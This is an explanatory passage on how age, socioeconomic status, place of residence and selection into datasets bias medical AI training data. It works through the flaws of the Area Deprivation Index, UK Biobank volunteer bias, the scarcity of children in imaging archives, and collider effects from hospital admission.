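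The dataset's paper, *VinDr-CXR* (2020), gives a median age of about 44 for the training images and 32 for the test images. These medians include only scans with a known age and sex, so the training median covers at most a third of the training images.

Missing ages were also related to the labels. Seven of the 17 radiologists who labelled the training images worked on files that mostly had no age, and together they marked three abnormalities. Perhaps those files came from a different source, such as routine check-ups. Whatever the reason, a model given "age missing" as an input could learn to treat it as a sign of health.

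A patient's recorded age may be correct but not be the age a study needs. Hospitals often let researchers search patient records through a tool called i2b2. In the version described by SC CTSI, a research institute in Southern California, the main age variable is the patient's current age, and a separate variable gives the age at each visit. If a woman was treated for asthma at 30 and is now 45, a researcher who uses the main variable will describe her as a 45-year-old patient.

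### Age bands, and what age stands in for

Researchers often group ages into bands, partly so that each group is large enough to analyse. A chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues compared insurance groups within four age bands: under 40, 40 to 59, 60 to 79, and 80 or older. Comparing patients within a band removes only part of the effect of age. Suppose the risk of a disease is 5% at 60 and rises by one percentage point a year. If one group of patients in the 60-to-79 band averages 64 years old and another averages 74, their risks will be 9% and 19%, and the whole gap is due to age. Insurance groups could easily differ in this way, because most Americans move to Medicare at 65 and the privately insured patients in that band are probably younger.

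Recording age in bands can hide a medically important change. Most women reach menopause between 45 and 55, so a band from 40 to 59 combines women before and after it. Exact age is a better guide to whether a woman has reached menopause, but it is still a proxy, and a doctor can find out by asking.

Age is also a proxy for accumulated disease and frailty. Older people have had more time to develop disease, and Dambha-Miller, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *Development of reporting guidelines for multiple long-term condition research* that 68.2% of people over 80 in the UK have at least two long-term conditions. Nearly a third do not. Frailty, the loss of physical reserve that makes a fall or an infection dangerous, also becomes more common with age, but a frail person of 70 may be at greater risk than a fit person of 85. A model given only age has to assign the same starting risk to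 everyone of the same age.

Chest X-rays offer some evidence that a patient's body can look much older or younger than their recorded age. *Age prediction using a large chest X-ray dataset* (2019) examined cases in which a neural network's age estimate was off by more than ten years. Some of the errors seemed to come from poor images, and others from patients who had more or less age-related disease than usual for their age. The paper illustrates this with a handful of images, so it can't show how often disease was the reason.

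Finally, age indicates when a person was born. People born in the same period share exposures such as wartime diets, smoking habits and vaccines. In data from a single year, age determines year of birth, so no analysis can separate the effects of ageing from those of generation. In records from 2010, for example, the 70-year-olds were born in 1940. A model fitted to those records and used in 2030 would be applied to 70-year-olds born in 1960, who grew up with different habits. Separating ageing from generation requires records from many years with real dates, but MIMIC-IV gives the real year only to within a three-year range.

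### Measuring one person's socioeconomic status

No single field records a person's income, education, occupation and wealth. The table lists the measures that come closest to describing an individual or a household.

| Measure | What goes in and how it becomes a value | How often it is missing | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Yearly household income, usually in bands, from a questionnaire | Nearly always in hospital records; some people decline to answer surveys | Ignores savings, household size and local prices |
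| Education | Highest qualification, often reduced to "degree" or "no degree" | Often in hospital records, less so in cohort studies | Older generations have fewer degrees |
| Occupation | Job title sorted into classes, or just employment status | Often, or out of date | "Retired" mostly indicates age |
| Insurance type | The insurer or programme that the hospital bills | Rarely in the US; of little use where everyone has the same cover | Medicare mostly indicates age |
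| Social-needs codes | Billing codes for problems such as homelessness | Nearly always | No code doesn't mean no problem |
| HOUSES index | Value, floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms of the home | When the address matches no property record | Lodgers, shared homes, flats |

Studies define these measures differently even when they use the same word. *An Equity Audit of a Statewide Cardiometabolic Risk Reduction Pilot Programme*, an Australian study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, recorded occupation as employed, unemployed, retired, home duties or student. These categories describe employment status, so a surgeon and a hospital cleaner are both "employed". The study grouped household income before tax as low, medium or high.

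Income is also a poor measure of financial reserves. A pensioner who owns a house outright may have a lower income than a young tenant in debt. A Swedish heart study, *Self-Report Tool for Identification of Individuals With Coronary Atherosclerosis*, grouped people by whether they could raise 20,000 kronor, about $1,900, within a week. The answer reflects savings, credit and family help, none of which appear on a payslip. Hospitals don't ask this question, so only researchers who collect their own data can use the measure.

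Insurance type is the most complete of these variables in US records because hospitals need it to get paid. But its categories change. Version 3.0 of MIMIC-IV, released in July 2024, widened them to Medicare, Medicaid, private, self-pay, no charge and other. Patients also change insurance. Lotfinia and colleagues gave each MIMIC patient the type that appeared most often across their admissions. This is reasonable, but a man with three admissions on Medicaid before he turned 65 and two on Medicare afterwards counts as a Medicaid patient throughout.

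The International Classification of Diseases includes social-needs codes, Z55 to Z65, for problems with schooling, work, housing, money and family. These codes are in principle the most direct record of hardship in a patient's file, but staff rarely enter them. In 2019, by Medicare's own count, fewer than 2% of people in its traditional programme had one on their claims. Patients are more likely to get a code if a social worker sees them or if they stay long enough for someone to ask. A code therefore partly reflects contact with care, and a model will tend to treat the great majority of patients, who have no code, as free of hardship.

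The HOUSES index, which the paediatrician Young Juhn and colleagues developed at the Mayo Clinic, estimates socioeconomic status without asking the patient anything. Software matches the patient's address to public property records and takes four facts about the home. It converts each to a standard score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and adds the scores together. A higher total suggests a higher socioeconomic status. According to Wang and colleagues, who reviewed research on equity in medical AI, Juhn's team used the index in a study of 590 children with asthma to find out whether lower-quality records for children of low socioeconomic status made models perform worse for them. But a lodger in a large house gets the owner's score, and someone who is homeless has no property to look up.

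### Scores for neighbourhoods

More often, researchers use an area deprivation index, which gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same score. The score is seldom missing. *Colorectal Cancer Care Delivery in Rural and Socioeconomically Deprived Areas of Maine* excluded 45 patients who could not be matched to a score, and kept 3,085.

The best-known US index is the Area Deprivation Index (ADI), which Gopal Singh developed in 2003. The University of Wisconsin publishes the most widely used version on a website called the Neighborhood Atlas. *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* explains how the score is made:

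1. Take 17 census figures on income, education, employment and housing for each block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people.
2. Multiply each figure by a weight and add up the results.
3. Rescale the sums to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.
4. Rank the block groups nationally as percentiles, with 100 the most deprived, or within each state in tenths.

The dispute is about the second step. Singh derived the weights from standardised figures, which put dollars and percentages on the same scale. If the standard deviation is $200,000 for house values and 10 percentage points for poverty rates, a difference of one standard deviation in either counts as 1 after standardisation. Without standardisation, the same differences count as 200,000 and 10, so with equal weights the difference in house values counts 20,000 times as much as the difference in poverty rates.

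The Wisconsin version appears to apply Singh's weights to the raw figures without standardising them first. Its makers haven't published enough detail to confirm this, so Petterson, in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, rebuilt the index with and without standardisation. The R² (the share of variation that two measures have in common) with the published scores was above 0.9999 for the unstandardised copy and 0.72 for the standardised one. Petterson concludes that the published index is in effect a weighted average of median income and median home value.

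Using home values to measure deprivation disadvantages poor people in expensive cities most. UAlbany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed* describes an analysis by Edward Hannan and colleagues of areas in and around New York City with high poverty, high unemployment and low education levels. The deprivation index they examined rated these areas as having very little deprivation because homes there are expensive.

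Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026), in *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, built a corrected version of the Area Deprivation Index and compared it with the original. The two differed by at least 20 percentile points in 26% of block groups. On average, the original placed rural areas about six points higher relative to urban ones than the corrected index did. This gap was widest in New York State, at more than 20 points. Not all of these differences come from the missing standardisation, because they also recalculated the weights and updated thresholds, for instance by replacing an income comparison that used cut-offs of $10,000 and $50,000.

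In the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *How measures of community need misread rural and urban areas*, Hannah Lang and Kimberly Rollings report a narrower test that better isolates the error. Standardising the ADI's inputs cut its disagreement with another index about which communities should have priority from 13.1% to 3.0%.

The ADI's makers, the Center for Health Disparities Research, defend it in *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool*, which cites nearly 1,500 peer-reviewed publications linking the index to health outcomes. This doesn't answer the criticism, because income and house prices also predict health, so an index made mostly of those two would show similar links. The publications do show that the flaw hasn't made the index useless. Gladish and colleagues found that both the original and corrected versions were associated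 with life expectancy in every group of areas they examined. The corrected version did significantly better only where the two disagreed by 20 points or more, and there it explained about six percentage points more of the variation.

The choice of version may therefore make little difference to a model that predicts deaths across the whole country. It matters much more for comparing poor patients in New York with poor patients in rural Kansas, or for deciding where money goes. Medicare has paid some groups of doctors and hospitals more for serving deprived areas, using the ADI as the main measure of deprivation. Robst, Cogburn and colleagues revised the index for this purpose, and Lang and Rollings say that Medicare's administrators have since moved to a standardised alternative.

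Some other indices combine socioeconomic status with other variables. The US Social Vulnerability Index includes the share of residents aged 65 or over and the share from ethnic minorities, according to *The obesity-related chronic disease index (ORCDi), a novel composite metric*. An analyst who uses it to measure poverty is therefore partly measuring age. *Area-based Deprivation Indices and Healthcare-Associated Infections* reports that the Social Deprivation Index is simpler, with seven indicators, and is available for several sizes of area.

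The English Index of Multiple Deprivation covers areas of about 1,500 people and combines seven domains. Statisticians rank the areas within each domain, convert the ranks to a common scale and add them with fixed weights: 22.5% each for income and employment, 13.5% each for education and health, and 9.3% each for crime, barriers to housing and services, and the living environment. Unaffordable housing makes an area more deprived in this index, whereas expensive housing makes it less deprived in the American ADI. The first tenth of areas is the most deprived in the English index but the least deprived in the ADI. The English index's health domain includes early deaths and illness, so a model that uses the index to predict death receives a little information about the outcome in its input.

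Researchers then choose their own cut-offs. A Californian study of irritable bowel syndrome, *Sex-based associations between neighborhood disadvantage and brain–gut alterations*, had so few participants from areas that rank high nationally for disadvantage that it counted a percentile of 5 or more as high. That definition covers nearly every neighbourhood in the United States. *Disparities in Timeliness of Cancer Diagnosis Across a Multi-Site Academic Health System* divided its own patients into thirds, so whether someone counts as deprived depends on who else was in the study. Studies can also use different addresses. *Area Deprivation and Social Vulnerability Are Associated with Pediatric Vision Screening Outcomes* gave children the score of their school's neighbourhood, which may differ from that of their home. Merging datasets like these would produce a "high deprivation" column with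 no consistent meaning.

### Why an area score misses half of the poor

Even a perfectly calculated deprivation index describes neighbourhoods, and most neighbourhoods contain both poor and better-off people. If a fifth of a population lives in deprived areas, and 40% of people there are poor compared with 10% elsewhere, then half of all poor people live outside the deprived areas.

| | Deprived areas | Elsewhere | All |
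|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Not poor | 120 | 720 | 840 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Half of all poor people live outside the deprived areas because the population there is larger, even though a smaller share of it is poor. Of the 200 people in deprived areas, 120 are not poor.

This makes the difference between poor people and others look smaller when areas are compared. Suppose 20% of poor people and 10% of others have a disease. The rate will be 14% in the deprived areas (28 of 200) and 11% elsewhere (88 of 800), so the difference falls from 10 percentage points to 3. As in the earlier example of age and insurance, the smaller figure is the original difference multiplied by the difference in the share of poor people, 0.10 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.03. If an analyst adjusts for area alone, most of the effect of poverty remains in the data and may be mistaken for an effect of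 something else.

The same dilution affects tests of a model. If the model detects 60% of cases among poor people and 80% among everyone else, its sensitivity will be about 69% in the deprived areas and 76% elsewhere. A hospital might accept this gap, which is much smaller than the 20-point difference between poor people and everyone else.

These figures assume that the area itself has no effect on health. If it does, through polluted air or a lack of clinics, the area score contains information that a person's income doesn't. This may be why, as Gladish and colleagues note, area indices often correlate with health about as strongly as individual measures do. A strong correlation doesn't make the score a good substitute for income, and it would be best to have both measures.

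### Place of residence

Place of residence covers at least three things: how urban the surroundings are, how far away care is, and what the home is like. US researchers usually measure the first with the Rural-Urban Commuting Area codes, which the Department of Agriculture assigns to census tracts. The codes run from 1, the core of a metropolitan area, to 10, the most isolated places, and are based on population density and where residents travel to work. A village whose residents commute to a city therefore gets a different code from an equally small village that is far from any town.

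Most studies merge place-of-residence codes into a few categories. The Maine cancer study grouped five-digit ZIP codes into four tiers, from urban to isolated rural. The Australian diabetes study used two categories, Melbourne and the rest of Victoria, which puts a large regional city together with remote farms. Gladish and colleagues also used two, based on the census definition of an urban area. "Rural" in one dataset may therefore include patients who would be classed as urban in another.

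None of these codes measures the distance to a hospital. Some rural towns have a hospital, and a patient at the edge of a city may live an hour from the nearest specialist. Travel time also depends on transport. Lang and Rollings point out that a person without a car may be unable to reach a doctor in the countryside but may simply take the bus in a dense city. Both cases count the same in an index based on the number of households without a car.

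Where people live affects both their exposure to disease and their chance of a diagnosis, sometimes in opposite directions. Damp housing can make asthma worse, and farm work can expose people to pesticides. But if the nearest lung clinic is two hours away, fewer of the people affected will have a recorded diagnosis. A model that uses postcodes learns the combined effect, and a low recorded rate could mean clean air or few doctors. Housing also affects both exposure and diagnosis. Overcrowding spreads infection, and tenants who move often may miss appointment letters.

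Residence also overlaps with income, partly because poorer people have less choice about where to live and partly because of how researchers measure deprivation. Rural homes are cheap, so the uncorrected Area Deprivation Index (ADI) makes rural areas look more deprived than they are on its other measures. Researchers who adjust for it also adjust for some of the difference between rural and urban areas, and may wrongly conclude that living in a rural area has little effect of its own.

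Timing can cause further mismatches. The SC CTSI tool keeps only the latest demographic entry for each patient. In data drawn from such a system, a man who lived beside a smelter for 40 years and then retired to the coast will be recorded only as a coastal resident. The Californian bowel study handled timing better, matching brain scans from 2013 to 2017 with the 2015 index and those from 2020 to 2024 with the 2020 index.

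Privacy rules then remove much of the geographic detail. A hospital that uses the list of 18 identifiers can give only the state and the first three digits of the postcode, and it must replace those digits with 000 if the area they cover has 20,000 people or fewer. A three-digit area can contain both a city and the farmland around it, so researchers can't use it to work out an urban-rural code or a neighbourhood score. A hospital can share full postcodes and exact dates in a limited data set, but only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify anyone. Alternatively, it could attach the deprivation percentile before deleting the address. About 2,400 block groups share each percentile, so it is hard to tell where a patient lives from the percentile alone.

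### How often studies report these variables

Reviews of health research show that studies report age and sex far more often than other demographic variables. *Engagement and Intersectionality in Digital Self-Management Interventions* (Ruddock, Yardley and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 studies of digital tools for people with asthma or chronic lung disease. All 27 reported age and sex, but only two reported socioeconomic status. In sleep research, *Inclusion, reporting and analysis of demographic variables in chronobiology and sleep research* found that 89% of studies reported sex, 12% education, 4% socioeconomic status and 2% profession.

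The exceptions tend to have a medical reason. *Consideration of health inequity in systematic reviews and primary studies* covered 248 observational studies of hearing loss. A third of them reported occupation, presumably because noise at work damages hearing, while fewer than 10% reported education, socioeconomic status or place of residence. Counts for residence depend on how it is defined. In *How equitable is digital rehabilitation for people after stroke?*, 52% of 87 papers met the criterion for residence, but a paper could meet it by recruiting from a particular hospital or region. One of the health app trials in *Consideration of inequalities in effectiveness trials of mHealth applications* gave the shares of urban and rural participants.

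Few of these studies involved AI models, but reviews of models describe a similar pattern. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* covered 68 studies of models that predict how patients will rate their own health. Of these, 65 included demographic data among the inputs, and 30 included any social information, which ranged from marital status and insurance to average income in the patient's postcode. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence Models for Time-to-Event Outcome*, which covered AI models for heart disease, found 20 studies that considered at least one social variable, most often ethnicity, education or income, and only two that considered a wide range.

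Even researchers studying fairness often leave out socioeconomic status. Wang and colleagues reviewed 20 empirical studies that had equity as a main subject. Eight assessed socioeconomic status, eight assessed age, and 16 assessed race or ethnicity. *Machine Learning Techniques Used for the Identification of Sociodemographic Factors* (González-Infante, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) found education, income and location among the most frequently used variables in 19 cancer studies, but it included only studies that used such variables, so the result does not show how common they are in cancer models generally.

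A variable missing from a publication may still exist in the hospital's records, but it is less likely to be recoverable from a public image archive. Lotfinia and colleagues worked with ten such archives and could compare patients by age and sex in seven, and by insurance in two. They made no comparison by income, education or place of residence in any of them. Without addresses, users can't link patients to a neighbourhood score or an urban-rural code.

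## Who gets into the data

Sex, age and income fields describe only people who have a record. Selection into a dataset happens in steps. A person has to fall ill, seek care, get a referral or a test, attend a hospital that shares its data, in some studies give consent, meet the inclusion criteria, and have a record complete enough to be kept after data cleaning. The chance of appearing in the dataset is the product of the chances at each step, so small differences compound. If one group is 10% less likely than another to pass each of these seven steps, its members are less than half as likely to end up in the data (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

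### Falling ill and seeking care

A dataset of patients reflects who gets the disease, which is often appropriate. Talwar, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Sex bias consideration in healthcare machine-learning research*, reviewed 52 machine learning studies of rheumatoid arthritis. On average, 74% of the participants were women, close to the 70% of patients worldwide who are female. They excluded another 40 papers because these didn't report patients' sex. Even though the average roughly matches the disease, a dataset of 1,000 patients with that proportion would give a model only about 260 men to learn from.

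The right proportion also depends on the region. Obra, Singh and colleagues, in *Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, give the example of the Kruis Score, which doctors use to diagnose irritable bowel syndrome. Its developers studied mostly women, who have the condition more often than men in Western countries, but in Asia the condition is about equally common in both sexes.

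Obra and colleagues collected 690 clinical decision instruments (scores and rules that guide a diagnosis or treatment) from MDCalc. Men made up 55% of the people in the studies behind these instruments, and outnumbered women in 242 of the 374 instruments compared. These figures don't prove that researchers kept women out, because some of the instruments concern men's conditions, such as testicular torsion. A fair comparison would need the share of women among patients with each condition. Twenty-five studies included only one sex, 13 with only men and 12 with only women. Most dealt with conditions that only one sex can have, but an exception was the HAM-D scale, which measures depression.

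People who are ill appear in medical records only if they seek care. *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* points out that records from hospitals and family doctors may therefore over-represent less healthy people. Insurance claims may over-represent healthier people, since those with existing conditions can find it harder to get cover.

*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) used data from All of Us, an American research programme that links volunteers' survey answers to their medical records. Of 134,513 participants, 43% reported trouble affording care in the previous year and 35% reported delaying it. These people were younger than the rest and more often female. After adjustment for age, they reported 14 of 15 common conditions more often, so they seem to have been in worse health.

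In a study by Zink and colleagues, people with poor access to care had less complete medical records. The study checked whether participants who reported any of 37 conditions also had them in their records. For 29 of the conditions, the diagnosis was missing significantly more often among people with poor access. Among participants who reported high blood pressure, for example, it was missing for 47% of those with poor access and 41% of the others. If half of all people with high blood pressure had poor access, they would make up about 47% of a dataset built from recorded diagnoses. This small loss probably understates the general problem, because everyone in the study had at least some medical record, which leaves out people who never see a doctor. The comparison also relies on participants' own reports, which are sometimes wrong.

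The team then trained a model to predict new cases of type 2 diabetes within two years. Its sensitivity was 66% for people with standard access, 58% for those with cost problems and 57% for those who had delayed care, although the AUROC did not differ significantly. When the team added self-reported conditions to the inputs, sensitivity in the group with cost problems rose to 69%, which suggests that gaps in the record caused part of the shortfall. The paper gives margins of error of less than one percentage point for these sensitivities, but they should be at least five points, because only about 310 of the 52,046 people in this analysis (0.6%) developed diabetes.

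### Referral, testing and the shortage of children

Family doctors order fewer routine tests for people they consider healthy or at low risk, according to *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis*. An archive of scans has no entry for patients whose doctors never ordered one, so a developer can't use the archive to identify those patients.

Researchers have measured the loss of children from imaging data at more than one step. Children are about 22% of the US population. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 4% for their share of imaging examinations in seven American health systems. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026), which describes the final version of the study, reports that children were 6,026 of the 512,608 people in public imaging datasets, or 1.2%.

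The fall from 22% to 4% has some good medical reasons, since children have fewer of the diseases that require scans and doctors try to spare them radiation. The fall from 4% to 1.2% happens after the scan, when hospitals and researchers decide what to publish. Cancer datasets, which contain mostly adults, don't explain the second fall, because excluding them from the team's earlier count raised children's share only from 0.9% to 1.1%.

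The shortage of children's images varies by type of scan. The datasets contain an estimated six adult images for every child's image in ultrasound, 128 in X-ray, 298 in MRI and 317 in CT. The ultrasound ratio overstates how well children are covered, because every child's ultrasound in the earlier count came from a single collection of heart scans, which would not help someone developing a model for kidneys.

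AuntMinnie's *Children 'almost invisible' in public imaging datasets* reports that a third of the 203 datasets in the final study gave no ages, so their patients can't be counted by age. Ages are sometimes lost when researchers combine old datasets into new ones. Erdman and colleagues found 16 such repackaged datasets. Eight of them drew on originals that included ages, but none of those eight kept them.

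Leaving children out of training data can cause errors in a predictable direction. Young children's hearts are larger relative to their chests than adults' are. In one study, models trained on adult X-rays wrongly flagged healthy children as having enlarged hearts, most often those under two.

### How admission alone creates a false association

Selection can leave people out of a dataset, and it can also create an association between two unrelated variables, as in the earlier pneumonia example. The size of this effect can be calculated.

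Suppose that 20% of a population of 10,000 people are poor, and that a disease unrelated to poverty affects 10% of people in both income groups. A hospital admits half of the people with the disease, whatever their income. For other reasons, it also admits 10% of poor people without the disease, perhaps because they have nobody to care for them at home, and 5% of everyone else without it.

| | In the population | Admitted |
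|---|---|---|
| Poor, with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Poor, without the disease | 1,800 | 180 |
| Not poor, with the disease | 800 | 400 |
| Not poor, without the disease | 7,200 | 360 |

Among the admitted patients, 36% of the poor (100 of 280) have the disease, compared with 53% of the others (400 of 760). Admission is again the collider, because poverty and disease both affect it. Checking whether the dataset includes enough poor people wouldn't reveal the problem, because they make up 27% of the inpatients but only 20% of the population.

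Odds, the number of people with the disease divided by the number without it, show where the association comes from. In the population the odds are equal in the two income groups. Among inpatients, the odds for poor people relative to the others are

(0.50 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.50) = 0.5.

The numerator is the admission chance of poor people with the disease multiplied by that of better-off people without it, and the denominator is the admission chance of better-off people with the disease multiplied by that of poor people without it. Poverty doubles the chance of admission for people without the disease but makes no difference for people with it, so the odds halve. If poverty also doubled the chance for people with the disease, the hospital would admit all 200 poor people who have it, and the rate would be 53% in both the poor and better-off groups.

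A model trained on these inpatients will predict a lower risk for poor patients than for others. This prediction is correct as long as doctors use the model for inpatients at the same hospital and admission practice stays the same. But if a family doctor used it to decide whom to refer, it would underestimate the risk of poor patients relative to others, even though the two groups' true risks are equal.

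Analysts can undo the distortion if they weight each patient by 1 divided by that patient's chance of admission. The 100 poor patients with the disease then count as 200 and the 180 without it as 1,800, which restores the rate of 10%. But this requires knowing the chances of admission, which a file of inpatients doesn't contain.

### Which hospitals and countries share data

Publishing patient data takes staff, money and computer systems. Alderman and colleagues note that poorer institutions may lack these, which can exclude whole populations. As a result, datasets rely heavily on a few places. Each of the four large chest X-ray archives that Rafferty and Rajan studied comes from a single institution: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and PadChest from a hospital in Spain. Three of the archives included patients' ages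 and sexes, and Rafferty and Rajan calculated the mix of patients in subsets of those three.

| Share of subset | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.4% | 45.4% | 52.9% |
| Under 40 | 19.1% | 31.8% | 6.3% |
| 40 to 65 | 48.6% | 56.3% | 31.1% |
| Over 65 | 32.3% | 11.9% | 62.6% |

Which groups are scarce depends on the dataset. PadChest has few young patients, and ChestX-ray14 has few old ones. ChestX-ray14 comes from the NIH hospital, which treats people taking part in research, and this may be why its patients are younger. In the PadChest subset, about 1,300 of the 20,817 images show people under 40. If a developer keeps a tenth of the subset for testing, only about 130 test images will show people in this age group, spread over six diagnostic labels.

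These percentages describe only part of each archive, because Rafferty and Rajan kept only images taken with the X-ray beam passing from back to front, which usually requires the patient to stand. Hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, from the front, so the subsets leave many of them out. *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis using general-purpose self-supervised representations* (2025) still puts the archives in a similar order, with median ages of 49 for ChestX-ray14, 61 for CheXpert and 62 for PadChest. The same paper gives 57 for VinDr-CXR, well above the figures from the dataset's makers, but most of the training images in that dataset lack a usable age.

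Users disagree about who the patients are even in the best-known archive, MIMIC-CXR. Rafferty and Rajan describe it as intensive care data. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes the patients as people who came to the hospital's emergency department, a much broader group.

An older study found a similar concentration across medical AI. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz examined papers from 2015 to 2019 that trained deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) for diagnostic tasks. Among the US studies whose patients they could locate, 71% used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states did not appear, according to their policy brief (Stanford HAI, 2020). These figures are old, but MIMIC and CheXpert, which come from two of those three states, are still widely used.

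Patient data are also uneven across countries. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of AI tools that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. Of the patient groups whose country was known, 62% came from high-income countries, 33% from upper-middle-income countries (mainly China), 5% from lower-middle-income countries and none from low-income countries. Within China and the United States, most patients were from affluent regions or cities. Researchers evaluated the tools on these patients, who may differ from those in the training data. Author affiliations for the 690 clinical decision instruments had a similar distribution, with 52% in North America and 31% in Europe, though a team's location is weaker evidence of who is in the data than its patients' location.

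Chen and colleagues also found that in 53 of the 83 studies that reported sex, one sex made up less than about 41% of patients. Men were the majority in 26 of these and women in 27, so the imbalance was common but did not consistently disadvantage women.

Data on particular conditions in women's health is also lacking. *Towards equitable AI for women's health* (Schor, Caolo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed data that researchers can download or request. It listed 84 sources, of which 47 were open and 26 were relevant to cancer. It found gaps in data on pregnancy, menstruation and common gynaecological conditions other than cancer, and on women in poorer parts of the world. The total overstates the supply of women's health data because it includes general resources such as MIMIC-IV and a British government statistics site. Several of the pregnancy datasets contain recordings or scans of the fetus,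 which may reveal little about the woman's health.

Pregnant women are also scarce in X-ray and CT data because doctors avoid these scans in pregnancy when they can. Obra and colleagues write that Western regulators once advised researchers to exclude women who could become pregnant, and that some later studies may have kept to male participants for consistency with earlier trials.

### Who volunteers

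Most people invited to join studies that ask for consent do not take part. UK Biobank, a store of health data and samples from about 500,000 people, invited 9.2 million adults between 2006 and 2010. In *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) compared the 5.5% who took part with those who did not. Women were more likely to join than men (6.4% against 5.1%), and people aged 60 or over were more likely to join than those aged 40 to 44 (9% against 3%). The participation rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived.

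UK Biobank invited only people aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centres, most of which were in cities. Children, people aged 70 or over and people in much of rural Britain could not volunteer.

Those who joined were healthier than the general population, a pattern known as the healthy-volunteer effect. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% smoked, compared with 22% nationally. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate was 46% below the national rate in men and 56% below it in women.

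Whether an unrepresentative sample matters depends on how the data are used. Fry and colleagues argue that researchers can still study how an exposure such as smoking relates to disease, because that relationship may hold in people who aren't typical of the country. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing associations in UK Biobank with the same associations in the census. All of them differed, and some had the wrong sign in UK Biobank. For example, people born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but slightly less likely to in UK Biobank. Perhaps older people in poor health were especially reluctant to travel to an assessment centre, which would make this a real case of the admission problem.

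These findings weaken the general defence of unrepresentative data, although most of the associations were still in the right direction. Such data poses a further problem for prediction models, which have to estimate actual risks. A model fitted to people who die at half the national rate will underestimate risk for the rest of the country unless its inputs account for the volunteers' better health.

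van Alten and colleagues corrected the data by weighting, as in the hospital example. They used the census to estimate each participant's chance of joining from education, housing, health and other characteristics. The weights removed 87% of the error on average. When the two variables under study played no part in calculating the weights, the figure was 69%, a better guide to what users can expect for things the census doesn't measure. Weighting also has a cost. A few people from rarely seen groups now count for many, so the weighted data are only as informative as a representative sample 32% of the size.

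### Inclusion criteria and incomplete records

Researchers next decide which patients qualify. *Deep convolutional neural networks to predict cardiovascular risk from computed tomography* describes a model trained on heart scans from families with roots in Framingham, Massachusetts, or elsewhere in New England. Men could take part from age 35 but women only from 40, presumably to limit radiation in women who might become pregnant. The training data therefore included no women in their late thirties. The developers also required complete risk-factor data for each participant.

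An eligibility rule can exclude people without mentioning any group. In the *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge*, a competition to grade COVID-19 on chest X-rays, the training images came from adults scanned between one day before and two days after a positive test. This excluded anyone who couldn't get a test in time. The organisers matched the test set to a target mix of ages and sexes but set no such requirement for the training images. In *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data*, a study of 79,354 people with diabetes required at least two years of earlier contact with the same health care organisation. This requirement gives a model enough history to work with but removes people who recently moved or changed insurance.

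Follow-up causes similar losses. Of the 690 clinical decision instruments, 177 (26%) relied on follow-up to establish the outcome, and for 70 of these, researchers contacted patients by phone or in person. People with an unstable address, no transport or no reliable phone are harder to reach. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a scan after a head injury, excluded patients they couldn't contact. Obra and colleagues infer that this favours wealthier patients, but they did not measure the incomes of those lost.

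Finally, analysts remove records with too little information, but sick people generate more data than healthy people. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 anaesthesia patients whom anaesthetists had graded by general health. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many. Requiring a minimum number of results would therefore remove mostly healthy people.

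Such a rule could also create another false association. A record can be full because the patient is very ill or because the patient has easy access to care. Patients with poor access whose records are full enough to be included will therefore tend to be very ill, and poor access will look more strongly linked to severe disease than it is. The direction of the error depends on the rule, since selection made poor people look healthier in the hospital example but would make them look sicker here.

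Analysts also delete whole categories. The CheXpert file that Lotfinia and colleagues used already excluded 39,323 images with at least one uncertain label out of five. If radiologists hedge more often about old people with several illnesses, the older patients who remain after this removal will tend to be easier to diagnose. Lotfinia and colleagues also treated any sex other than male or female as missing, including the value "O" in PadChest. Alderman and colleagues list such removals among the ways health data can become biased.

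Linking two datasets also loses patients. MIMIC-CXR doesn't include age or sex, so researchers get them from the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* matched 57,270 of 60,547 patients and warns that the 3,277 unmatched patients may differ systematically from the others.

Readers often can't tell from a published study who was in the training data. *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology* found 27 studies that described the training of AI models for eye disease. Only seven reported the patients' average age, and only seven reported their gender. Of 37 later studies that tested such models on new patients, 29 reported average age and 28 reported gender.

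## How a label comes to mean different things for different patients

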